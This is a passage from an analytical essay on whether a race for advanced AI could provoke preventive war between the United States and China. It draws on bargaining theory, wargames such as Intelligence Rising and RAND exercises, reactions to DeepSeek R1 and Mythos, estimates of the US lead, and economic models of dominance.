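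At least one analyst has proposed that Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to reaching AGI first. This is one person's advice, not policy, but it shows that preventive attack has been proposed for the state currently ahead as well as the one behind.

### False beliefs and public warnings

Mueller argues that the pace of AI progress and its real effects matter less for deterrence than what decision makers believe about them. Several mistakes could lead to war. A state might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. A state with better AI might overestimate its power and push a rival too far. Both sides might also expect to win. Rendall and colleagues think this is more likely if neither can measure the other's AI or tell whether enemy code is already inside its systems.

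A state's fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could lead to war in a crisis that began over something else. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to coolly plan a first strike, because the gains would seldom justify the risk. He is more concerned that in a crisis each side would fear that the other was about to strike. The result would be a pre-emptive attack, and both sides could be wrong about the other's intentions. Estimates of preventive war such as Burdette and Demelash's do not directly measure this danger.

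These arguments leave experts who expect powerful AI in what Import AI calls a trap. Persuading leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may tempt them to attack, but saying nothing will leave them unprepared. Mueller advises the country in front not to exaggerate AGI's military benefits, though he concedes that governments have little influence on this debate compared with companies, which can attract investment by making large claims. Perry World House expects weaker incentives for secrecy and haste if policymakers come to agree that first-mover advantages are small. But Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders who dismiss superintelligence may also neglect the danger of losing control of it.

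Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would make false beliefs less dangerous. In her chapter of the 2025 collection, Kreps sees the main danger as a long period before AGI when nobody knows what rivals can do. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would give everyone the same expectations. Brundage in effect replies that speed is itself the danger, since competitors cut corners on safety and a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Kreps makes a stronger case for openness than for speed. A shorter period of uncertainty leaves less time both to make mistakes and to correct them, and in the bargaining models a fast shift in power causes wars that a slow one of the same size would not.

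## Wargames and simulations of a race for advanced AI

In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders and decide how to respond to a crisis. Watching them can show how real leaders might reason, but not how likely a war is. If rivals attacked in 30% of games about an AI race, that would be the rate for those players, under those rules, once a race had reached the stage the game describes. If the real chance of reaching that stage were one in ten, and real leaders behaved like the players, the overall risk of attack would be 3%.

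### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build very powerful AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players. The designers produced a revised version in 2023 with more detailed rules for AI policy, but none of the 43 games used those rules.

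The players form four teams, usually the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, military power and cyber power. A turn covers two years. In each turn a team divides its research capacity among AI projects and chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. AI advances through four levels, and the top level includes AGI. Teams can keep their choices secret, and each team commits before learning what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the results from the scores, dice and personal judgment.

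A surprise might arise in the fourth turn. Alphabet's players assure both governments that safety comes first, but secretly put most of their researchers on the last step before the top level. China's players spend one action on chip factories and the other on hacking Alphabet. The American government spends both its actions on winning an upcoming election. The facilitator compares China's cyber power with Alphabet's and rolls a die.

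If the hack succeeds, the facilitator privately tells the Chinese players how close Alphabet is. They then have one turn to negotiate, steal the system or attack, while the American government may still know nothing. If the hack fails, the Chinese players may first hear of the project when Alphabet announces it is deploying the system, which leaves them little or no time to stop it.

Facilitators can also surprise players by announcing a breakthrough made outside the game's four teams. Players who thought they were winning also often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their models or research secrets.

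### What the players did

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching the top level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count, and they use "attack" broadly. Their example is a joint cyber operation in which China and Tencent try to halt or steal Alphabet's research. Other games ended in conventional fighting, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Players who were losing the race therefore seem to have often turned to sabotage or force, but there is no way to tell how often they chose each.

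China also used force to get more computing power. In about a third of the most recent games, it invaded Taiwan and seized the island's chip factories. The loss of chips slowed Western companies but did not stop them, and it increased mistrust.

The facilitators think the runner-up felt justified in attacking because it saw the leader's success as a threat to its existence. This is the motive for preventive attack in the bargaining models, and players seem to have arrived at it without anyone teaching them the theory. Running the games made the facilitators considerably more worried about direct military conflict over AI.

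As a remedy, they propose an agreement, made before anyone reaches the top level, that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states afterwards. They recognise that the winner might break it. For example, China could promise to let Western countries build their own systems and then refuse once it was strong enough, which is the commitment problem again. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building limits into the AI systems and letting the other side verify them, but this would require unprecedented cooperation on each country's most sensitive technology.

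Only a few games produced a deal to slow AI development or pursue it jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with large research resources was not. Cheating was harder when the players had put more work into verification.

Building up cyber power seemed to cause more instability than building up armed forces, possibly because teams could build up cyber power in secret but usually had to build up armed forces in public. This explanation would fit Debs and Monteiro's model, in which peace depends on whether a rival can see the decision to arm.

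A single team dominated less often than one would expect in a race. Several teams often reached the top level in the same final turn. Occasionally, one team gained such a large advantage in cyber power that the game ended before any team reached that level.

No team ever delayed deploying top-level AI because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. This was the case even though many of the players knew a lot about AI risk and some worked on it. Games went better when players paused before AGI was within reach, although the facilitators consider such caution less realistic.

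### Officials facing a claim of AGI

RAND's exercises concentrate on how one government would respond to sudden news. Their format predates the current interest in AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a "Day After" exercise on information warfare that RAND ran six times in the first half of 1995, and says that earlier versions dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons. In RAND's AGI newsletter, Girven counts 52 runs of nine AGI scenarios over about a year. Each run lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players a run.

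*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, in which participants play the US president's senior national security officials. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company unexpectedly claims that its own system has reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

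They had trouble judging whether either claim was true. A 12-month deadline might be realistic or absurd, and a company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate. They also did not know whether being first would bring a lasting advantage or what AGI would let its owner do. They wanted the government to be able to answer these questions quickly.

The participants disagreed about how the United States would suffer if China developed advanced AI first. Their views on first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

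How much time participants thought they had also mattered, and this depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Two advisers could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the president had to act that week. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

These results fit Burdette and Demelash's view that the pressure to attack depends on what leaders expect AGI to do. They do not prove it, because participants who already wanted to confront China may have found it easier to believe that being first was decisive. All the participants were also advising the American president, and China's moves were scripted, so the exercise provides no evidence of how Chinese leaders would react.

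### Designers' assumptions

Some of the patterns in Intelligence Rising come from its rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that government policy was slow and reactive. This pattern reflects the designers' view of the world, so it does not confirm that view.

They also made AI progress faster than they expected, partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end of a game. Real progress was later closer to the game's pace than they had thought. But in the bargaining models a fast shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one, so the pace may have caused some of the attacks. Long turns have a similar effect. A team that discovers a rival's project one turn before completion can take only two policy actions in response, although two real years would allow many rounds of talks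 and countermeasures.

The attacks by runners-up are better evidence than the slowness of governments, because no rule required players to attack. But the designers still influenced the players' choices by making military and cyber power count towards victory.

Designers may also keep changing a game until it gives the result they expect. An article in War on the Rocks describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, apparently played by AI models. Earlier research had led the designers to expect escalation, but the states avoided war. The designers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, which gave it a slight advantage, and the states avoided war again. Next, the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Exploring a game this way is reasonable, but anyone who saw only the last version would get a misleading idea of how easily such a crisis escalates.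 The second version is also weak evidence that a modest shift in power need not lead to war.

The same three people helped design the game Intelligence Rising, ran it, judged the players' actions and described the results. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

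### Players who are not leaders

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 7 elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and 8 entirely online. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half the players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. They knew the technology well, but few had experience deciding whether to use force.

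This matters most for the findings about China. Players usually portrayed its government as consistent and at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and the facilitators gradually became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race. But most of the players were from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles, so their portrayal is weak evidence of what Chinese officials would do. The games are also weak evidence that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president would disrupt agreements, as it usually did in play, because even American players found it hard to switch convincingly from one party to the other.

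RAND has recruited more senior players for some of its exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises whose 119 participants included senior government officials. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026), 15 to 20 senior German, Dutch or French officials at a time played cabinet members. But the first exercises were about a virus that someone had made with AI, and the second were about criminals who used an AI model for cyberattacks, so they are better evidence of how officials handle an AI emergency than of whether they would attack a rival to prevent one.

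### Decisions without real costs

Starting a war in a game kills nobody, and losing one does the player no real harm, which probably makes players too willing to use force. But players also do not feel the fear, public anger or threat to their careers that might push a real leader to attack, so they could instead be too reluctant to use it.

The end of a game distorts behavior more predictably. Many of the broken agreements and attacks in Intelligence Rising came in the closing minutes, when players had no later turns in which to suffer the consequences. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated race game, restraint likewise depends on there being later rounds. Real leaders expect to live with the consequences of an attack, but they might still act like players in a final turn if they believed that a rival's AI would soon leave them unable to influence anything.

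Players also skip the kind of detailed study that provided reasons against proposed American raids on China's nuclear plants in 1964. In a game that lasts an afternoon, the facilitator estimates an action's odds of success and someone rolls a die to decide the outcome.

### Testing the effect of warning

To learn whether early warning makes an attack more or less likely, designers would have to run the same game many times and randomly vary when players hear of a rival's breakthrough. In Two Moonshots, participants who thought they had little time also held different beliefs from the others, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

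Some designers already build games as experiments. Another War on the Rocks article describes Tantalus, a game about deterring cyberattacks that is meant to produce large datasets from human players. Each player chooses an action and then hears any threats other players have made in response. A game about AI could use a similar structure and warn some players three turns ahead, some one turn ahead and others not at all.

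If late warning led to attack in 40% of games and early warning in 20%, designers would need about 80 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 43 games in total, the chance would be roughly 30%. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations, which would be enough if they used one scenario and differed only in the timing of the warning. Girven counts 52 runs, spread over nine scenarios.

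## How governments have reacted to AI advances since 2025

Since 2025, AI advances have surprised governments in reality as well as in wargames. The real surprises were all less dramatic than the simulated breakthroughs, but the responses to them give limited evidence of how governments act when an AI advance catches them unprepared.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model worked through problems step by step, as OpenAI's best public model did, and anyone could download it. A week later, the American chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry. R1 briefly matched the best American system in February, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

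Officials in Washington had expected export controls on advanced chips to prevent this. Langan Riekhof and Lin give two reasons for the mistake. Policymakers seldom talked to the researchers and companies who knew from China's papers, patents and commercial activity how far it had come. China watchers also assumed that progress depended on better hardware, so they did not consider that Chinese engineers might tailor their software to the weaker chips they had. That technique was decades old but had gone out of fashion as computing power got cheaper. DeepSeek had even published a technical report on the model underlying R1 about a month earlier.

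Congress banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a military AI strategy based on the principle that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. The budget did not match the strategy, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Two bipartisan bills, one on chip sales and the other on the theft of American models, were still awaiting a vote in mid-2026.

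Restricting chip exports is the most obvious way to slow China down, but the US has both tightened and loosened its restrictions. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, but it reversed the decision that summer. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Commerce Department has since made it harder for data centres elsewhere in Asia to rent computing power to Chinese companies. The administration would hardly have allowed Nvidia to sell China better chips if it thought it was about to lose a decisive contest, so either it was less alarmed than its speeches implied or commercial interests outweighed its alarm.

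The shock did change how Americans talk about the race. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that many in Washington are still "living in the DeepSeek shock", although evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind. When she visited and asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Her evidence is informal, but it fits the bargaining models, which emphasize expected power. When another Chinese model, Kimi K3, topped a coding leaderboard in 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation.

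### Mythos and the Five Eyes warning

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted who could use it, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found that Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so Mythos might do worse against a well-protected one.

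Finance officials were among the most alarmed by the news. Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, hosted some of them during the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He reports that finance leaders and central bankers brought up Mythos in private as often as slow growth, energy prices or debt, even while the United States was at war with Iran. A senior American official told him that OpenAI and Google were not far behind. If so, withholding Mythos from the public could leave only a limited time for repairs.

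On June 22 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

Their advice was much less dramatic than the forecast. They told business leaders to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who could log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this was new. They also urged companies to use AI to defend themselves. They did not name any hostile state or AI company, or make any threats.

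Press accounts went further than the agencies did. The Guardian's headline, *AI models that can take down governments and business months away* (2026), is much more alarming than anything in the agencies' text. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the agencies expected such abilities to become broadly available within the year, which is a reasonable reading of "months" but more precise than what they wrote. It also points out that they cited no secret sources, so an outsider can't tell whether they knew anything that the AI companies had not already published. The statement is good evidence that the agencies were worried, but weaker evidence of how fast the danger was growing.

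Washington also moved to control access. The Guardian reported that earlier in June the Trump administration had decided to block foreign nationals from using Fable, a later Anthropic model. Such a rule restricts a commercial product somewhat like a weapon, and it affects allies as well as rivals.

The US government was also in a dispute with the company that had caused the surprise. Anthropic had been the first to put a leading AI model on classified American networks, under a contract worth $200 million. When it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. Formal models of an AI race usually treat each country as one player, but in 2026 the American lead belonged partly to a company that was in court against its own government.

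### Chinese reactions to American AI

China had its own AI shock in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Unlike R1, AlphaGo surprised researchers too. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on the methods behind the program, people had expected computers to need at least another decade to beat the best Go players.

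More than 280 million people in China watched the AlphaGo match, and some called it a "Sputnik moment" (*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, 2023). In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI and build an industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030. It already supported AI before the match, so AlphaGo probably hastened the plan more than it inspired it.

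Within about three weeks of AlphaGo's match, a leading Chinese military journal had published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for command in war. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) saw the result as a turning point because a machine had handled complex tactics well enough to suggest that AI could one day help commanders make decisions. AlphaGo changed what Chinese officers thought the next war would require, although it changed the military balance even less than Sputnik had, since a program that plays Go cannot be used to fight.

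More recent Chinese writing is about a more direct danger. On November 23, 2026, the New York Times published correspondent Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers fear AI will help American forces detect, track and strike the missiles China would need for retaliation. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

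A rough calculation shows why such a cut would matter to a country that hides missiles on trucks. Suppose a launcher drives at 30 km an hour and an American missile needs 20 minutes to reach it. If the decision to fire takes 30 minutes, the launcher could be 25 km from where a satellite saw it when the missile arrives. If the decision takes 90 seconds, that distance falls to just under 11 km, and the area the launcher could be in is less than a fifth as large. That area still covers more than 350 square kilometres, so the attacker would also have to follow the launcher while the missile was in flight.

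These studies are not state policy. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) stresses that the review contains no official statement from Beijing and no proof that AI can already locate the missiles. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) note in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* that China has published no strategy document on military AI, so foreigners often have to infer its policy from what officers and academics write. The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, is among the more official outlets and checks its articles for agreement with party and military positions. It published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* on January 21, 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, as part of a long-running series on AI in war. But an approved essay shows only that the leadership lets officers discuss a topic, not that it has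 made a decision. Military researchers are also paid to look for threats, so their studies probably express more alarm than the leaders feel.

The fear also predates today's AI. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cites Chinese analysts who warned in 2018 and 2019 that precise conventional weapons and better tracking could threaten China's nuclear forces.

China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. Xi Jinping met senior officials that month to discuss military uses of AI. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. The United States has about 3,700.

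Fear of AI cannot have started China's nuclear build-up, which began before the current AI boom. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes an expansion over the past decade, and outside analysts found the new silo fields on satellite images in 2021. Fear of AI could still be a reason to continue the build-up, and according to the New York Times review it could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. Fearon expects a state that worries about its deterrent to respond in this way, by adding silos and submarines. This is far safer than a first strike, but it also gives the United States more to worry about.

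Diplomacy has mostly dealt with who gives the order to fire. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear launches. The retired American general Shanahan sees a growing international consensus on this principle (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). However, no official talks on AI's role in nuclear decisions followed, and a leader with full control could still order a launch because of a false warning. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the New York Times that nobody is handing the launch decision to AI, but that AI will shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch. In 2026, two Chinese military institutes similarly warned that AI could amplify false data along the chain of command.

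### How large the lead is

Analysts usually measure the American lead over China in months. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones in general ability by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that figure, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and said the lag could grow to nine.

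AISI's estimate of the lag is lower, at four to seven months in 2026 compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. AISI compared models that anyone can download with the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Its figure is therefore most useful for judging how soon criminals will have the hacking abilities that leading companies now restrict. It is a less direct measure of what the Chinese state has, since China may also have unpublished models.

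The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one of the same models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a wider range of subjects. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind and that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap, and that the American agency probably has a political agenda. The two governments disagree about how large the gap is and which way it is moving, though their different tests may explain much of the disagreement.

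Estimates in percent are even harder to interpret. The Stanford index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure for October, based on a benchmark where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4. But on another index, which Tom's Hardware quoted in November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%. When a test is easy for two models, both score near the top even if one is much more capable, so a 3% gap on one test can be consistent with a lag of half a year.

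The lag is so short partly because Chinese companies copy American models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese counterparts, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks that distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, eliminates about half of that lead. The evidence for this split is thin. But the copying is extensive enough that the NSA (2026), America's signals intelligence agency, issued a warning about it in September with the FBI and the agency responsible for civilian cyber security.

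A rival that can copy has less reason to attack, because its weakness is temporary. American efforts to stop the copying could therefore raise the risk of an attack. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways round them. If the defences held and the chip controls also tightened, the lag might grow towards 13 months, and China would lose its cheapest way of catching up. That would strengthen the American position but, in the bargaining models, also increase the temptation to sabotage it.

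### Whether armed forces can use a lead of months

The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months in AI effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to turn the technology into an advantage in battle. They need clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may use the system for what, and connections to older equipment not designed for it. Many systems also depend on an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or sensors at the front. The US Army announced a project in March 2026 to develop AI that works with poor communications, but it is at an early stage.

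China has similar problems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which officers and defence experts discuss the difficulties of developing and using military AI. China has still been trying to buy it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, surveillance and targeting. These requests predate DeepSeek's R1, so the model's success did not create the demand. The Japan Times' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed off a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 km an hour. The display came within weeks of R1's release, so it is better evidence of enthusiasm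 than of a working military system.

But slow adoption does not cancel a lead. If both armed forces need three years to adopt a new model, the one that gets it seven months earlier will still have it in service seven months earlier. The lead disappears only if the follower adopts faster, for example in 29 months instead of 36. A stronger version of the argument is that countries differ more in how fast they adopt AI than in how good their models are. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, argues roughly this in The Cipher Brief, where he writes that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and is more willing to use them. Horowitz's research on earlier weapons gives this view some support, since an organisation's ability to change was often what mattered.

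Hacking is the main exception. An intelligence agency could use a model like Mythos almost immediately, because it already has the staff and the targets and needs no new vehicles or doctrine. A few months' lead might then be enough to break into many networks before their owners secured them, and an intruder can keep access after the lead ends. The argument would also fail in an intelligence explosion, when the lead could grow while militaries were still writing requirements for new systems.

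### Why nobody has used force

Governments have reacted to these surprises with export controls, bans, new strategies, public warnings, some spending and talks. None is known to have attacked another's AI programme to stop an advance. Espionage and sabotage may have been more extensive than is publicly known.

This is encouraging, but the theory of preventive war would have predicted peace in these cases anyway, because no nuclear power had good reason to think that it would soon be helpless. R1 was public before Washington became alarmed, so there was nothing left to prevent. It also brought China closer to the American level but not past it. Mythos came from the United States, which was already ahead, and China could expect to have something similar within a year. The Chinese researchers who worry about their country's missiles are describing a future danger, which China can still reduce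 by building more silos and submarines.

A larger shock might remove several of these reasons for restraint at once. If AI were shown to track mobile missile launchers reliably, it would directly threaten China's nuclear deterrent. Visibly faster research would also make it doubtful that a country that was behind could ever catch up.

Such a shock would also test how fast governments can act. The American ban on DeepSeek in defence and intelligence agencies became law about 11 months after R1's release, and the Five Eyes warning came about 11 weeks after Mythos was announced. Those delays did little harm because the balance of power was changing slowly. If leaders believed that a rival would gain a decisive lead within a few months, controls and negotiations at that pace would come too late, and the faster options are mostly sabotage and force.

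## Whether a breakthrough could entrench authoritarian rule

A rival's lead in AI would be most alarming if its effects were permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". An authoritarian state might get far enough ahead to coerce other countries. A ruler might use AI to make his control at home permanent, even without a lead over foreign rivals. Or a small group in any country, including a democracy, might use a sudden lead to seize power. These dangers depend on different technologies and face different obstacles, so evidence for one may be only weak evidence for another.

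### Domination by the leading state

*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state with AGI would not automatically gain power over others. It describes mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges.

Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to conquest, the most obvious way a breakthrough could entrench authoritarian rule, and even the American atomic monopoly did not make Stalin give up what he held. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the British research group Forethought, considers whether the country that leads in AI could instead become dominant simply by growing until every other economy was negligible by comparison.

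Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. AGI might change this because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would do more work and so produce more output to spend. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

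Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. At any moment the country's growth rate is k times its output, so bigger economies grow faster.

Suppose a leader with 60% of world output and a bloc with the other 40% both follow this formula, without trading or copying each other's technology. The leader starts growing at 3% a year.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share of world output |
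|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 69% |
| 30 | 30% | 86% |
| 33 | 300% | 98% |

The leader gains only 9 percentage points in the first 20 years, then 12 in the last three. A rival that judged the danger by current shares would react late. Under the formula, output becomes infinite soon after year 33, so the formula can only describe a period before energy or some other resource runs out. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

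Alliances can reverse the result. With the same k, a leader that starts with 40% of world output and faces four separate economies of 15% each would have 56% after 30 years. If the four traded so freely that they grew as one economy, the leader would fall to 14%. Forethought therefore thinks a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Forethought estimates that the United States alone could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain. China might also pass half if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

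Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. AGI would supply mental work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American company could earn a lot by having its AI teach workers in a German factory to build robots, but the robots and some of the know-how would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block many of its own companies' most profitable sales. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a very different policy, in which the United States seeks dominance by exporting its technology.

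Forethought thinks a leader is most likely to make the effort if a bloc of allies wants to leave authoritarian countries behind, perhaps by extending today's chip export controls. A democratic bloc therefore has the best starting position. Its members might hesitate because a majority could later leave the rest behind in the same way, but Forethought expects a shared ideology to outweigh that fear. A leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials, though this possibility is much more remote.

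In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a more detailed model for RAND. In the model, a leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI spreads more widely, wide use yields lessons that improve the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware, while imitation narrows the gap. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each with randomly chosen settings. In about 20% of them, the two sides tended back towards parity. In 39 to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusted, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the rest, the gap kept growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

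These figures depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 for the yearly rate at which a technological lead grows or shrinks by itself. The rate was positive in about five in eight simulations, so these assumed something like an intelligence explosion from the start. That assumption was present in 96% of the hundredfold cases. The upper limit of 0.50 depends on a guess that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed would survive imitation. Sytsma also leaves out alliances, which are central to Forethought's argument.

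The model is more useful for showing what a follower loses by reacting late. In the hundredfold cases, Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich.

| Follower's response | Hundredfold gaps avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gaps avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong effort to slow the leader's AI and restrict its hardware | 12% | 93% |
| Strong effort to keep the leader's AI out of other markets | 1% | 19% |

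A follower that is taken by surprise can still recover if there is no intelligence explosion, although only about 80 simulations support that finding. When there was an intelligence explosion, even a strong response that began much earlier worked only about a quarter of the time.

Sytsma does not claim that such an income gap would give the leader control, and it might not. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, a poor nuclear power that a much richer one dares not invade. But countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would find it much harder to refuse the leader's demands.

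### Permanent control at home

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat* why the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, partly because senior officials who had feared one tyrant did not want another. Their leaders could also see that freer countries were richer. Caplan therefore worried about technology that would prevent such changes, for example by extending a ruler's life or exposing disloyal officials. He worried even more about a world government, because no freer country would be left for comparison. He guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

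AI could make dictatorships last much longer without making any of them permanent, because permanence would require a very low yearly risk of collapse. A dictatorship with a 4% chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for another 17 years. If new technology halves the risk, that becomes 34 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the regime would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 0.07%.

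The best data on whether AI helps rulers come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI and found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

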